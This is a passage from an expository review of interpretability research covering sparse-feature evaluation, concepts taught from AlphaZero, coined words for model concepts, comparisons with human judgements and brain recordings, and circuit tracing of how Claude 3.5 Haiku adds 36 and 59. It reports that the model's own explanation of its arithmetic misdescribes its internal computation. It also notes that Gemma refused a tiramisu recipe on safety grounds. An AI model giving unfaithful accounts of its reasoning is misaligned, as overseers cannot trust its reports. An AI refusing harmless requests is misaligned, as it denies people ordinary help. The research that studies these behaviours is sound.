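Leaving out the label prevents a bad label from making a good feature look bad. For example, the "Stark" feature that Heap and colleagues found would do well in an intruder test despite its poor label. So would a feature whose examples have a family resemblance that people notice but struggle to describe, as they do with faces.

On Paulo and Belrose's features, however, one of the label-based scores agreed with the human results just as well. Fuzzing, which also highlights tokens, had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.48 for detection, which tests whole passages. Highlighting may therefore matter more than whether there is a label.

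The intruder test is also lenient about features with several meanings. Imagine a feature that is active equally often on cats and on cars, and a judge who always picks the passage that has no partner. The four activating passages are all about the same topic one time in eight, and the intruder is then obvious. Three times in eight, two are about cats and two about cars, so the intruder is still the only one without a partner. In the remaining half of cases, three are about one topic and one is about the other. The judge then has to guess between that one and the intruder. The expected score is

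1/8 + 3/8 + ½ × ½ = 75%

This is higher than the average human score of 64%. A feature can therefore score well in the intruder test even if it has two entirely unrelated meanings.

People can also spot the intruder when the category they have in mind is too broad or too narrow. The intruders come from passages that activate other features, so few will be near misses, such as a passage about Utah for a feature that is active on Colorado.

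The test also doesn't check whether the network has learned anything. The feature for "trainers" in Heap and colleagues' untrained model should be very easy to recognise, because the same word is highlighted in all its passages. Paulo and Belrose didn't include random networks in their comparison.

Another version of the experiment tested whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activated the feature, and the judge had to pick the one that did so at a different strength from the others. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. When four were weak and one was strong, it was right only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong passage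 seemed the clearest example of what the others had in common. In both cases, the strong and weak examples of many features differed in ways that a judge could detect, so someone who learns a feature from its strongest examples may misjudge the rest.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may also be able to learn new concepts from a network. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human, so it is a good place to look for such concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from AlphaZero and tried to teach four of the world's best players the concepts those vectors represent.

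They didn't use a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, the researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero preferred in its search and several that it considered worse. They then looked for a vector v that distinguishes them, by solving this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activation vector at one step of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is the one at the same step of a worse continuation. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, a vector of zeros would solve the problem, so the real procedure presumably has some further requirement to exclude it.)

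The sum of absolute values resembles the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, but it drives most of the coordinates of v to zero. Each concept therefore involves few neurons, whereas the direction of a sparse feature can involve every neuron.

Many of the resulting vectors were of no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a vector only if it could be reconstructed better from directions typical of AlphaZero's own games than from directions typical of human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. The second filter tests novelty indirectly, since a concept could be rare in recorded human games and still be familiar to grandmasters.

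An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts that no other player studied. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

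All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7 out of 12 and a third from 3 to 5 out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But they also report eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those counts, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

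More importantly, there was no control group of players, so the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts, such as to consider moves that look unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think that such strong players already look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers compared concept positions with random ones only when teaching the networks, which improved much more with the concept positions.

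It can be hard to say what the players learned from a concept. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn. White then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

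If that improvement reflects the concept, a person can start to apply a network's concept before anyone has described it well. It could also be luck, because there were only four puzzles at each stage. The 2023 version describes the opposite result for another concept, which involves favouring space on the board over extra pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new one afterwards.

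The same version also tests whether AlphaZero uses vectors found in a similar way. When the researchers added vectors for known strategic themes to its activations, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the method, but humans had already named those themes. The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is less direct and comes mainly from how the researchers selected them.

### New words for machine concepts

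Schut and colleagues could teach with examples alone because grandmasters are used to learning from puzzles. They suggest that other fields may need new language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new language more generally in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They expect a model's concepts to differ from ours even when they look the same, and they propose coining words for the model's concepts.

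One of Hewitt and colleagues' examples is a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Because the word is familiar, readers may assume that the neuron treats irony or mixed feelings as they would. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that we don't yet know how it differs from the human concept. It would be sensible to do the same for many labels of sparse features. But a new word has to come with examples or a description, because readers can't otherwise know what it covers.

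Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but argue that it could be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but would have trouble forming words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to want new words, but it suggests only that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient, whereas their title claims that it makes understanding impossible.

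They also show how to teach a language model a new word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, using prompts that contain the word and pairs of better and worse answers. Because the other weights stay fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of the three experiments, Gemma, an open model from Google, learned new words for human concepts. One word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen target. Uniform random guessing has a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the second word, the model needed far fewer guesses.

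The remaining experiment tries to convey a machine concept to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote an effusive one. Asked for an "extremely not good_M" one, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 across 50 answers of each kind.

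The word therefore partly captures how Gemma rates answers, and a reader can learn something about those ratings from the refusal that the English word "good" would not convey. But Hewitt and colleagues report no experiment in which people learn good_M and then apply it to new answers. A test like the grandmasters' would be easy to design. People could sort answers by how good_M they are, study examples with Gemma's scores, and then sort new answers. A control group would do the same with shuffled scores.

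Another possibility is to ask the model what a new word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) includes prompts that ask for a "~like answer", where "~like" is a learned word, and have the model first describe how it will respond. When the user wants to understand its behaviour, the model describes a patient and clear response. When the user wants to understand it "as a language model", it describes a response that is "really, really enthusiastic and a little bit goofy". These descriptions suggest two rather different meanings for the word, and a reader would still need to check them against the model's answers.

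## Comparisons with human similarity judgements and brain recordings

People can learn to recognise a feature even if nothing in their own thinking corresponds to it. Some researchers also hope that sparse components are closer to human thought than the activations they come from. Psychology offered some support for this hope, since a sparse model had already described people's similarity judgements well.

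### Sparse dimensions in people's choices

In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues modelled how people answer odd-one-out questions about pictures of 1,854 objects. Their model gives every object a score on each of a set of dimensions. To compare two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results, which gives the dot product s. Of three objects i, j and k, the probability that people pair i with j and reject k is

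e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

The pair with the largest dot product is therefore the most likely to be judged most similar. Suppose that there are three dimensions, for food, redness and vehicles:

| Object | Food | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The dot product is 2.25 for the strawberry and the banana, 1 for the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The formula predicts that about 72% of people reject the fire engine, 21% the banana and 8% the strawberry. If the banana is replaced by a sheet of white paper whose three values are all zero, the formula predicts that 58% pair the strawberry with the fire engine, because colour is then the only thing any two of the objects share.

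The researchers fit the scores to people's choices instead of choosing the dimensions themselves. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score high on it. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, a model fitted to 1.46 million choices predicted new ones almost as well as disagreement between people allows. The model had 49 dimensions that people could interpret, such as "colorful" and "animal-related".

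However, the modellers imposed the sparseness themselves, by not allowing negative scores and by adding a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, much like the one in a sparse autoencoder. People's choices alone can't determine the dimensions, because dot products stay the same when all the objects rotate together. If we rotate the first two columns of the table by 45 degrees, the strawberry's scores become 1.77 and −0.35, the banana's 1.06 and −1.06, and the fire engine's 0.71 and 0.71. The predictions stay the same, but the two new dimensions mix food with redness and would be hard to name.

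Hebart and colleagues showed that a sparse description of people's choices can work well, which wasn't guaranteed, but people's minds may not use that description. The number of dimensions also isn't a count of human concepts, since it rose to 66 when the researchers used 4.7 million choices, even though the predictions had already stopped improving.

### The same task for a network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the image classifier VGG-16 the same task. They based its choices on the dot products of its activations just before the output. They fitted a sparse, non-negative model to 20 million of these choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices. The model of the network's choices had 70 dimensions, and the model of the human choices had 68.

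Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, for example as food, technology, round or green. Two experts then judged whether each dimension was visual or semantic (about what a thing is or what people know about it). The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while a much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, such as one for things that are green and organic. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, which also appeared when text embeddings replaced the experts' judgements.

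Mahner and colleagues put the same constraints on both models, so sparseness alone doesn't make a set of dimensions human-like. The network sorts pictures into categories very well, but it apparently relies more on appearance than people do when they judge similarity.

The researchers also tested whether the names given to the network's dimensions were accurate. They generated pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, located the parts of photographs that mattered most to it, and changed the colour, shape or background of objects. The results largely fitted the names. But when the researchers compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones, they found that the network's only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than their names suggested.

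### Expert neurons

Whereas Mahner and colleagues' dimensions come from a model of the network's choices, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues' (2025) *ExpertLens* uses neurons of the network itself. The researchers, at Apple, take 400 sentences that contain a word such as "cat" and 1,000 from the sets for other words, and rank them all by how active a given neuron is. The neuron is an "expert" on cats if the cat sentences are concentrated near the top of the ranking, with an average precision above 0.5. An average precision of 1 would mean that every cat sentence ranks above every other sentence.

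Two concepts are similar if they have many experts in common:

overlap = (neurons expert in both) / (neurons expert in at least one)

If "cat" has 200 experts and "dog" has 250, and 90 neurons are experts in both, the overlap is 90/360, or 0.25.

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the overlaps with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. In the Pythia family of language models, the correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model they tested and 0.79 for the largest. People's ratings correlate with each other at 0.84. The overlaps also grouped related concepts, placing animals near other animals and connecting "driver" to "bus". After one training step, the overlaps did not correlate significantly with people's ratings, so the model learned this structure during training.

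These results did not depend on choosing only a few very specialised neurons. Raising the threshold from 0.5 towards 0.9, which leaves fewer expert neurons, reduced agreement with people. Using the scores of all the neurons gave about the same agreement as the 0.5 threshold.

In the journal version, Fedzechkina and colleagues (2026) report that the experts agree with people significantly better than the features of sparse autoencoders do. How much this counts against the features depends on how the researchers selected them. Researchers find experts by using labelled sentences to search all of the model's MLP and attention layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, usually from one layer. If the features were chosen by their automatic labels, the experts could agree better with people because their selection used more information. A fair comparison would use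 the same sentences to select features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers.

Even then, overlap might be the wrong measure. A good dictionary could have one feature for cats and a separate one for dogs, so their overlap would be zero, the same as between cats and buses. The directions of the features could still show that cats are closer to dogs than to buses, as the directions of the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz features do for those two landmarks in Claude 3 Sonnet. A low overlap score could therefore just mean that the features separate similar concepts sharply. Comparing the directions of features selected from the same labelled sentences would give much better evidence about whether the features are human-like.

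### Predicting brain responses

Brain recordings offer a way to compare models with people without asking for any judgements. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels, each of which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers play sentences to people in a scanner, run the same sentences through a language model and try to predict each voxel's response:

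response ≈ c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The z's are either the model's feature strengths or the coordinates of its ordinary, dense activations. The researchers fit the constant c and the weights w on some sentences and test the prediction on others.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used existing brain recordings of eight people listening to 200 sentences in a 7-tesla scanner. The features came from two public dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with the nested Matryoshka design and one with JumpReLU. Every prediction could also use surprisal, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Surprisal is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that occur.

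For each voxel, a LASSO regression, which sets most weights to zero, selected a small set of features, and a second regression fitted the final weights. About 18 Matryoshka features per voxel predicted responses about as well as dense activations put through the same procedure. The JumpReLU features did somewhat worse. Both sets of features did better than a control that paired brain responses with activations for the wrong sentences.

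For voxels that respond to how hard a sentence is, surprisal alone did as well as any set of features. Features helped with voxels that respond to whether a sentence is abstract or concrete. They also suggested what some previously unexplained voxels respond to. In one group of these, the useful features concerned people and their relationships. Lepori and colleagues searched for more voxels with this profile and found them mainly in five of the eight participants. Although the search did not use location, about 80% of those voxels were in or near a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the same features predicted well but in a different way. The labels therefore helped the researchers form a plausible hypothesis more directly than dense activations would have.

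The features that best predicted brain responses were very general. The Matryoshka dictionary has about 32,000 features, and the 128 in its smallest nested set predicted the responses better than all the others together. This doesn't suggest that the brain and the model share many specific concepts, but voxels may be too coarse to reveal such shared concepts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared several sets of predictors on brain recordings of eight other people, who had listened to about six hours of stories. The features came from a dictionary of 16,384 features for GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 sorted them into semantic, grammatical and other kinds.

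| Predictors | Mean correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Dense activations | 0.310 |
| All sparse features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Main directions of variation in the dense activations | 0.251 |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
| As many random features as semantic ones | 0.198 |

Dense activations predicted slightly better than all the features together in each of the eight people, even though the activations have only 1,600 coordinates. The fourth row is also a dense comparison, but it leaves out part of the activations. The comparison with random features in the last two rows shows that the semantic features are especially useful. It provides little evidence about sparseness, because the random features are sparse too.

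### Kinds of meaning and regions of the brain

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to know where in the brain the semantic features predict best. They divided these features into five kinds, for concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and space. They used three earlier programmes of brain research to predict which of five regions each kind should fit, and this gave 10 predicted combinations out of 25. Seven combinations were significant, and six of those were among the 10 predicted. If the seven had fallen at random, about three would be expected among the 10, and the probability of six or more would be 0.7%.

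Features for concrete things should predict brain responses best in regions that earlier studies linked to concrete things, and on the whole they did. This result goes beyond showing that features predict brain responses in general. The features also fitted the expected pattern much better than did ratings of single words for qualities such as concreteness and emotion.

Some details call for caution, though. The paper reports seven significant combinations, one of them unexpected, but then lists eight, all of them expected. One of the 10 predictions has support from only one of the three research programmes, although the researchers' rule required two. They also report that removing the semantic features lowers the explained share of variance by 0.14, even though the full model explains only 0.092. Some of these may be reporting errors, but the results need an independent replication.

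The pattern concerns large groups of features. If it holds up, it would show that the model separates broad kinds of meaning in a way that also matters to the brain, but not that any one feature in a group matches something the brain represents.

### Why prediction is weak evidence of shared concepts

Features will usually predict the brain about as well as dense activations do, whether or not they are anything like human concepts. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector x as b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Suppose that some set of weights w predicts a voxel from the dense activations. Then

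w·x ≈ w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

The right-hand side is a prediction from features, with w·d₁ as the weight of the first feature, w·d₂ as the weight of the second, and so on. The features of any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well enough can therefore replace them in the prediction, even if nobody can name any of those features. Guo and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 95% of the variance in GPT-2 XL's activations, and the remaining variance predicted almost nothing about the brain. It is therefore unsurprising that the features did not do much worse than the dense activations.

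The algebra may require every feature in the dictionary, so it doesn't explain why as few as 18 were enough in Lepori and colleagues' study. But when the procedure that selected those features was applied to coordinates of the dense activations, it kept a similar number and predicted equally well.

The fitted weights also contribute to how well the features predict brain responses. One of the Matryoshka features is active on descriptions of places and scenes. It was among the selected features for 156 of the 160 voxels that respond most to abstract sentences, and stronger activation predicted a *weaker* response in those voxels. Descriptions of places tend to be concrete, so the feature is a useful sign that a sentence isn't abstract. It can therefore help predict the voxels' responses even if they don't represent scenery and the model has no feature for abstractness.

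An even clearer example is a feature that is active only on the first token of a sentence. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so if this feature's strength is 12, its average is 1.2 for a sentence of ten tokens and 0.8 for one of fifteen. All the sentences had the same number of words, and rare words tend to split into more tokens, so the average is a rough measure of how common the words are. The feature was one of the two selected most often in the brain's language regions. It predicts responses in many people, but nobody would say that it matches a human concept.

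Fitting can also affect comparisons with similarity judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores a network's odd-one-out choices using its unmodified activations, then scores them again after adjusting the activations with a matrix fitted to people's choices. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* fits a similar transformation. For activations with 1,000 coordinates, a full matrix has a million weights. Testing on new pictures guards against a fit that memorises the answers. Even then, a high score after fitting shows that the network has the information needed to judge similarity as people do, but only the score before fitting shows whether it already arranges the pictures that way.

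### Comparing sparse and dense on equal terms

To find out whether sparseness itself brings a model closer to the brain, researchers would have to compare sparse and dense predictors that contain the same information. They could describe the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation vector both by its feature strengths and by its ordinary coordinates. For each description, they would then use the same small number of predictors per voxel, say 1, 5 or 20, selected in the same way. If the voxels respond to the properties that individual features represent, the sparse description should reach a given accuracy with fewer predictors than the dense one.

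A search over 32,000 features is also more likely to find a few that fit a voxel by chance than a search over 2,304 coordinates. Comparing the features with a dictionary of 32,000 random directions would show how much of any advantage comes from having more features to choose from.

The fitting method has to distinguish nameable dimensions from arbitrary mixtures of them. Ridge regression, which Guo and colleagues used, can't do this because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, and rotating the predictors can leave both that sum and the predictions unchanged. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which does change under rotation, so it favours dimensions that each explain a lot on their own.

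Lepori and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this design, because it used LASSO and ended up with similar numbers of sparse and dense predictors. The sparse features were chosen from a larger pool, which gave them an advantage, but they lacked whatever information the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Features from one dictionary performed about as well as the dense predictors, and those from the other did slightly worse. Similarly, Murphy and colleagues found that sparseness in word vectors didn't improve predictions of brain activity.

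Some evidence from vision points the other way. Lepori and colleagues cite a 2025 study by André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla, in which separating a network's activations into sparse features increased its measured similarity to the brain. Longon and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that superposition can hide structure the network and the brain share. This is plausible for measures that depend on what each component responds to, but less so for a regression that can freely recombine the components.

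Similarity judgements allow a simpler test that needs no fitted weights. Researchers could compute a network's answers to odd-one-out questions twice, once from the dot products of its dense activations and once from those of its feature strengths. The answers can differ because the second method counts features as separate even when their directions overlap. If the feature strengths agreed with people more often than the dense activations did, and those from a random dictionary did not, this would strengthen the case that sparseness is part of what makes a representation human-like.

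## How a language model adds 36 and 59

Similarity judgements and brain recordings let researchers compare how a network and a person arrange concepts, but not how they use them. To compare that, researchers have to follow a computation from the input to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for several tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one of the clearest examples, the sum 36 + 59, the model apparently gets to 95 without carrying the one, although it writes that it carried the one when someone asks how it did the sum.

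### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in the network, so it doesn't show how the model gets from one layer to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a transcoder, which uses the activations entering an MLP block to predict the block's output. Its features are also sparse, but each one reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

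The features are an imperfect replacement for the MLP blocks. In a smaller research model, the version built from features chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features missed. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one, which uses the features alone. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of the error nodes, so the match doesn't show that the features work as the model does. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no inputs in the graph, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

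The next step is to calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a feature has strength a and its connection to a later feature has weight w, its contribution is

A = a × w

The contributions add up to the later feature's total input, because the researchers hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed for that prompt. Suppose a feature for numbers ending in 6 has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If the only other contribution is 1 from an error node, features account for two thirds of the input.

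Even a short prompt can have millions of such connections. A program prunes the graph, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group those with similar roles by hand and draw a diagram with one box per group. Once the labels and groups are final, they return to the original model, change all the features in a box and check whether the later features and the answer change as expected from the diagram.

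Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which they call a biased sample.

### The size and the last digit

For sums, the researchers could describe features much more precisely than usual. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. A feature for totals near 92, for instance, appears as a diagonal band on its plot. Within this set of sums, the plot completely describes when the feature activates, so nobody has to guess from a few examples.

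On 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the answer. One for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. Other features deal with the last digits. Those for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that pair, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it. The number 92 fits only the estimate, and 85 fits only the last digit, but 95 fits both. (Ameisen and colleagues divide the estimate further, into a rough path and a more precise one.)

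In the method children learn at school, carrying the one makes the answer 95 instead of 85. The model uses its estimate of the sum to choose between them. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

The lookup features resemble the addition table that people memorise, but the network may have had little choice. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose that a feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from two numbers a and b. Its input would have the form f(a) + g(b), and we can choose f and g so that the threshold is zero. To be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

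f(1) + g(4) > 0 and f(2) + g(3) > 0

Adding the two and regrouping gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the network needs an intermediate step between the numbers and their sum. If any network of this kind needs such a step, finding one is weak evidence that the model adds as people do.

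The interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, this suppressed the later last-digit features but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer would fit a second 9 in place of the 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. They also changed whole groups of features at once, usually in the layers where the change had the most effect. The tests are therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any single connection.

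The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model predicts that a period of 38 to 39 minutes starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. Together, these examples are much better evidence that the model uses the feature as its label suggests than an effect on one kind of prompt would be.

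### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but when the researchers traced how the model had got 95 in that conversation, they found the same estimate and last-digit features as before.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch to how the model learned to explain sums and to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do them as training adjusted its weights towards correct predictions, which could produce any method that worked. Nothing in training required the explanation to describe that method.

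The account could still be true in other cases. If the model writes out its working digit by digit, each digit becomes input for the next step, and the model may then actually carry. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to compare that reasoning with the internal computation.

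Researchers can name the addition features and, on two-digit sums, check exactly what they match. Interventions confirm that the model uses at least the main groups of features. But although the steps have accurate names, the procedure as a whole differs from the one in the model's explanation and the one in a school textbook.

### People estimate too

People may sometimes add this way too. Someone in a shop might round 59 to 60, get 96 and subtract 1. Someone checking a bill might notice that the total should be in the nineties and end in 5, which is close to what the model does. Asking people how they add would not settle whether they use such methods, because their explanations might also repeat what they learned at school. Errors and response times would be better evidence, since different procedures should fail on different sums.

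| Procedure | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | Sums that should be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the one | 85, after forgetting to carry | those with a carry, such as 36 + 59 compared with 36 + 53 |
| Rounding and correcting | 96 or 97, after forgetting to subtract 1 or adding it instead | those with no number close to a multiple of ten |
| Combining an estimate with the last digit | 85 or 105 after a bad estimate, or another number in the nineties after a wrong last digit | larger ones, if estimates get rougher with size |

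A forgotten carry or a bad estimate could produce an answer of 85, but a forgotten carry always makes the total too small, while a bad estimate can be too high or too low. Adults and models rarely get such easy sums wrong, so researchers could put people under time pressure and compare their errors with the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. A model has no response time in the human sense, because each token passes through the same number of layers, but researchers might use its probability for the right answer instead.

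Lindsey and colleagues' evidence shows that the model doesn't add in the way it describes. They report no human data on these sums, so we can't tell from their results how far the model differs from people.

The same caution applies when a trace resembles human reasoning. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas come between those for Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A person might also reason through the state, but the graph has direct connections from Dallas to Austin as well, a shortcut that some people might also take.

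### What goes into the boxes

The published diagram of the sum is far simpler than the computation it summarises. In the smaller research model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out those that represent only that the prompt is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't explain which number it outputs. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the features in a simplified diagram could produce on their own, although researchers who traced verb agreement through neurons did measure this.

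Grouping features by hand is often reasonable. When the model forms an acronym, for example, three features are active on the word "digital" in different contexts, and all that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with D. But drawing features as one box can also make them look more unified than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Either the model has no single component for saying "during", or the transcoder split it into several, and a box labeled "during" would hide this uncertainty.

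Even features for arithmetic can be mislabeled. The researchers at first looked only at ordinary texts and mistook a lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. Both labels fit those texts, but only a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 7 + 8. The wrong label would also suggest that the model already has the last digit at the step where it works that digit out. The researchers found the mistake by looking at the plots of 10,000 sums. No comparable complete list of cases exists for features about refusing harmful requests, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels there to be much less exact.

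Researchers can partly measure how much a graph loses when nodes are left out. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which means roughly that it accounted for 87% of the input to the nodes that matter. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. These scores don't measure everything that is missing, because the graphs don't explain why the model's attention moves information from one place to another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Similarly, the graph for 36 + 59 shows what happens to information about the two numbers at the equals sign, but not why the model moved it there.

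The design of the transcoder also simplifies the result. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that the layer-by-layer graph showed, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other along the path.

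Even accurate labels depend on a choice of vocabulary, so the same computation can look like mental arithmetic or like trigonometry. "Ends in 6" describes how we write a number, but a last digit of 6 can also be described as one of ten positions on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models in terms of such circles, much like those behind the sums with months. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show essentially the same method at high and low precision, although some features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit the circle description.

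### Automating the groups

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that covered all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give the features' descriptions to a language model and ask it to form the groups. The model's groups scored as well as those made by people on automated interpretability metrics. For questions like the one about Dallas, the model formed a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts.

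This saves a lot of labour, but the groups still depend on the labels. If a feature's description is wrong, the language model will put the feature in the wrong group. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may favour groups that make sense to people, whether or not the traced model uses the features in them the same way. The Dallas questions can't reveal this bias because the expected intermediate step is a familiar concept.

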